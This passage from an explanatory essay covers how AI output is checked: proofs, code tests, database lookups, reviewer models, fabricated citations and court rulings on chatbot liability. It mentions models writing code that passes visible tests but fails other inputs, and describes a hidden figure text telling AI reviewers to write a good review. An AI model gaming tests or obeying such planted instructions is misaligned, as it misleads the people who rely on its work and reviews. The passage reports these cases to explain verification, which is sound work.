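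The manuscripts without Lean code had received only ordinary checking, and OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend suspects that more errors will turn up. The three withdrawals count only the papers in which someone had found a fatal mistake within a day, so they don't give an error rate for all 722.

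Formal checking has succeeded in mathematics, but it can't establish facts about the world. A computer can prove that sales of £89,000 are below a threshold of £90,000, but somebody has to look up what the government's threshold is.

### Code tests and databases

Programmers often check a model's code by running it on inputs for which they know the right output. Suppose a model writes a program to identify leap years, and a programmer tests it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. If the program only checks whether the year is divisible by four, it passes all three tests but gives the wrong answer for 2100, because years ending in 00 must be divisible by 400 to be leap years.

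Adding tests reduces the chance of missing an error, but slowly. A program that fails on one input in a hundred has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing 100 random tests, and it takes about 300 tests to bring that chance down to 5%. Rare inputs such as the year 2100 may need their own tests, which somebody has to think of. A model that can see the tests may also write code that passes them but handles few other inputs.

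Testing code has a great advantage over reading it, because the program either produces the expected output or it doesn't. Checking a database can give a similarly clear result when the question is whether something exists. A program can look up a court case, a drug or a scientific paper in seconds, and if the database is complete, a missing record is strong evidence that the model made the item up.

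Such lookups can cover far more text than people could read. Retraction Watch describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Even a simple lookup involves some judgement about what counts as a match. The researchers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, needed AI to separate fabrications from harmless differences such as shortened titles.

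The lookup also has to cover the whole reference. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial about academic freedom. At least nine of its 31 references named nonexistent articles, the wrong journals or inaccurate authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they had not written. A program that looked up only the author or only the journal would have found a match. Even a real paper with the right title may not support the claim it is cited for, as the searches in HalluHard showed.

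### A second model

A second model can check things that no database covers, such as whether an answer addresses the question. This check costs little and takes seconds. If the two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but agreement doesn't show that they are right, because both may have made the same error.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when several models work on the same answer in turn. They ran 500 chains with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B on questions from ten fields. Each model received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new version. An early mistake could therefore survive, disappear or grow along the chain.

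On average, errors did not accumulate in chains of three models. A hallucination score that runs from 0 to 1 fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, a reduction of about 36%. But the score for factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later models apparently removed some unsupported claims but introduced errors into some correct ones. A company that added two reviewing models could therefore get answers with fewer unsupported claims but no better accuracy.

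The improvement is hard to interpret because of how the study measured hallucination. Software split each answer into claims and scored them partly by their similarity to a list of verified facts, the kind of comparison search engines use to match pages to queries. "The threshold is £85,000" and "the threshold is £90,000" are very similar by that measure. The rest of the score came from a language model, which has the weaknesses of any grader model. The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 could mean that the later answers contained fewer false claims or that their wording was closer to the reference list.

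The text under review can also contain instructions to the reviewer. Retraction Watch describes a paper with a tiny message hidden in a figure, in the same colour as the graph, instructing any AI reviewer to write a "balanced but ultimately good review". The publisher retracted the paper. Nobody has shown that the message changed a verdict, but hidden instructions like these might influence a second model used as a check, whereas they can't influence a proof checker.

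### When the reviewer doesn't check

In May 2026 the American filmmaker and author Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects the concept of truth. Within a week, *The New York Times* contacted him about quotations that appeared to be false or misattributed, and he confirmed that AI had made them up. He had used ChatGPT and Claude while working on the book.

Rosenbaum said he marked the information that came from AI and sent it to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher. But the tech journalist Kyle Orland pointed out that fact-checkers are used to assuming that an author has copied direct quotations word for word. A checker who assumes this will pass a made-up quotation as long as it sounds like something the person would say.

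The errors varied in how hard they were to spot. The journalist Kara Swisher didn't recognise herself in the tone of her quotation, and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said hers misrepresented her views. Both could see the problem at once, but most readers couldn't. A quotation from Meredith Broussard was real, but the book credited it to one of her own books instead of the radio interview it came from. Another, from the philosopher Lee McIntyre, contained several words that were invented, although he said it didn't misrepresent his views. Even an expert on his philosophy would have had to compare the quotation with its source to find the invented words.

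*Wired* had printed an extract a few days after publication, and its editors said they had verified every quotation in it. Their job was easier because the extract was much shorter than the book. Even so, the example suggests that a reviewer's instructions matter as much as the reviewer's skill. Someone told to "check this chapter" may look up only what seems doubtful, and fluent errors seldom seem doubtful. Reviewers are more likely to catch those errors if they are asked to find the source of each quotation and compare the words.

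Expertise didn't keep bad references out of the editorial on academic freedom either. Its three authors were the journal's own editors, who presumably knew the literature well, but they couldn't explain to the publisher how the references got there. Taylor & Francis retracted the editorial in November.

### Who answers for the error

The best-known early case about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to its reply, he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked in the reply, didn't allow claims after travel.

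Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have read the linked page, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages.

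In 2024 the news site The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for business owners was telling them they could do illegal things, such as take a share of their workers' tips. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings. These protected the city more than the users, because a business owner who followed the chatbot's illegal advice would still have broken the law. In early 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would shut it down to save money.

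The person who files a court document is responsible for errors in it. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions about AI-invented material, usually fake citations. It contained 1,455 decisions by May 2026. The software vendor Vaquill reports that the list had grown to 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. That is about five more a day, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin found later. The list leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, so the number of affected filings must be higher.

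Most of these lawyers could have caught an invented case by looking it up. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Checking that a case is accurately cited is harder than checking that it exists, because somebody has to read the case.

A 2026 ruling in Munich concerned Google, which both runs the AI and shows its output to the public. Its AI Overview had answered a search about a German publishing house by saying there were signs of fraud. The summary seems to have confused the publisher with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the publisher to those companies, and the first source listed didn't mention the publisher.

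In LG München I (2026), the regional court held Google directly liable and ordered it to stop making most of the disputed claims. An ordinary search engine is usually liable for other people's pages only after someone reports a clear violation. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it reworded and rearranged the material and added claims that weren't in the sources. Only Google controlled the AI and its algorithms. The publisher didn't have to show that Google was at fault to get this kind of order.

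Google's lawyers argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a statement's author is normally liable even if readers could disprove it with more research. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which has to be right even for people who never open the paper. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. That reasoning fits the experiments on fluent answers, in which many people never check what they are told.

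The ruling is an interim order from a lower court, and Security Management reports that Google plans to appeal. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) argues that German courts are converging, citing related decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. That conclusion seems premature. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a case in Berlin, decided four days after the one in Munich, in which the court refused to treat AI summaries as the search company's own commercial statements. The Berlin judges thought that users understand them as summaries of other websites. Their case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so both decisions can stand for now, but they rest on opposite views of how users understand AI summaries. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the matter when it hears the appeal from Hamm.

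The legal basis of a claim affects how much checking helps a company. Where liability depends on reasonable care, as in *Moffatt*, a company that tests its chatbot and corrects known errors has a better defence. Under the Munich reasoning, a court could still order such a company to stop publishing a false statement, though the company would be less likely to publish one.

### Forty errors a month

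Suppose a travel company's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month, and 200 of them (2%) are wrong. If the company adds a check that catches 160 of those errors (80%), 40 wrong answers still reach customers each month. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious those errors are.

Say that 160 of the original errors are minor, such as a wrong opening time, and cost £5 each. The other 40 are serious, such as a wrong refund deadline, and cost £500 each. The same 80% can then have very different results:

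| What the check catches | Errors that remain | Their cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 160 minor, 40 serious | £20,800 |
| All the minor errors, none of the serious ones | 40 serious | £20,000 |
| 80% of each kind | 32 minor, 8 serious | £4,160 |
| 120 minor errors, all the serious ones | 40 minor | £200 |

In the second row, the company has removed four fifths of its errors but less than 4% of the harm. This is a real risk because the errors that slip through a check are rarely a random sample. A database lookup will catch an invented hotel but not a real refund rule applied to the wrong ticket. A second model may miss an error that it would also make. Human reviewers tend to catch what sounds odd and miss plausible errors, which then reach customers who can't spot them either.

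False alarms can also lower the catch rate in practice. If the check flags 5% of the 9,800 correct answers, staff have to review those 490 as well as the 160 real errors, a total of 650 answers a month. At five minutes each, this takes about 54 hours, and three out of four flagged answers turn out to be fine. A reviewer who gets used to this may start approving them without looking. If she approves half of the 160 real errors, 120 errors reach customers instead of 40, although the software still catches 80% in every test.

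To find out which errors remain, the company has to examine answers that passed the check. A random sample of 500 would contain only about two mistakes, too few to show a pattern. It would do better to start by sampling answers to the questions where mistakes cost most. If 1,000 of the answers concern refunds and contain 30 of the 40 errors, a sample of 200 refund answers should include about six. The company could then have the chatbot show the refund policy word for word, or send those questions to staff. At five minutes each, answering all 1,000 by hand would take about 83 hours a month. That is worth paying for if the 30 errors cost £500 each, but probably not if they cost £5 each.
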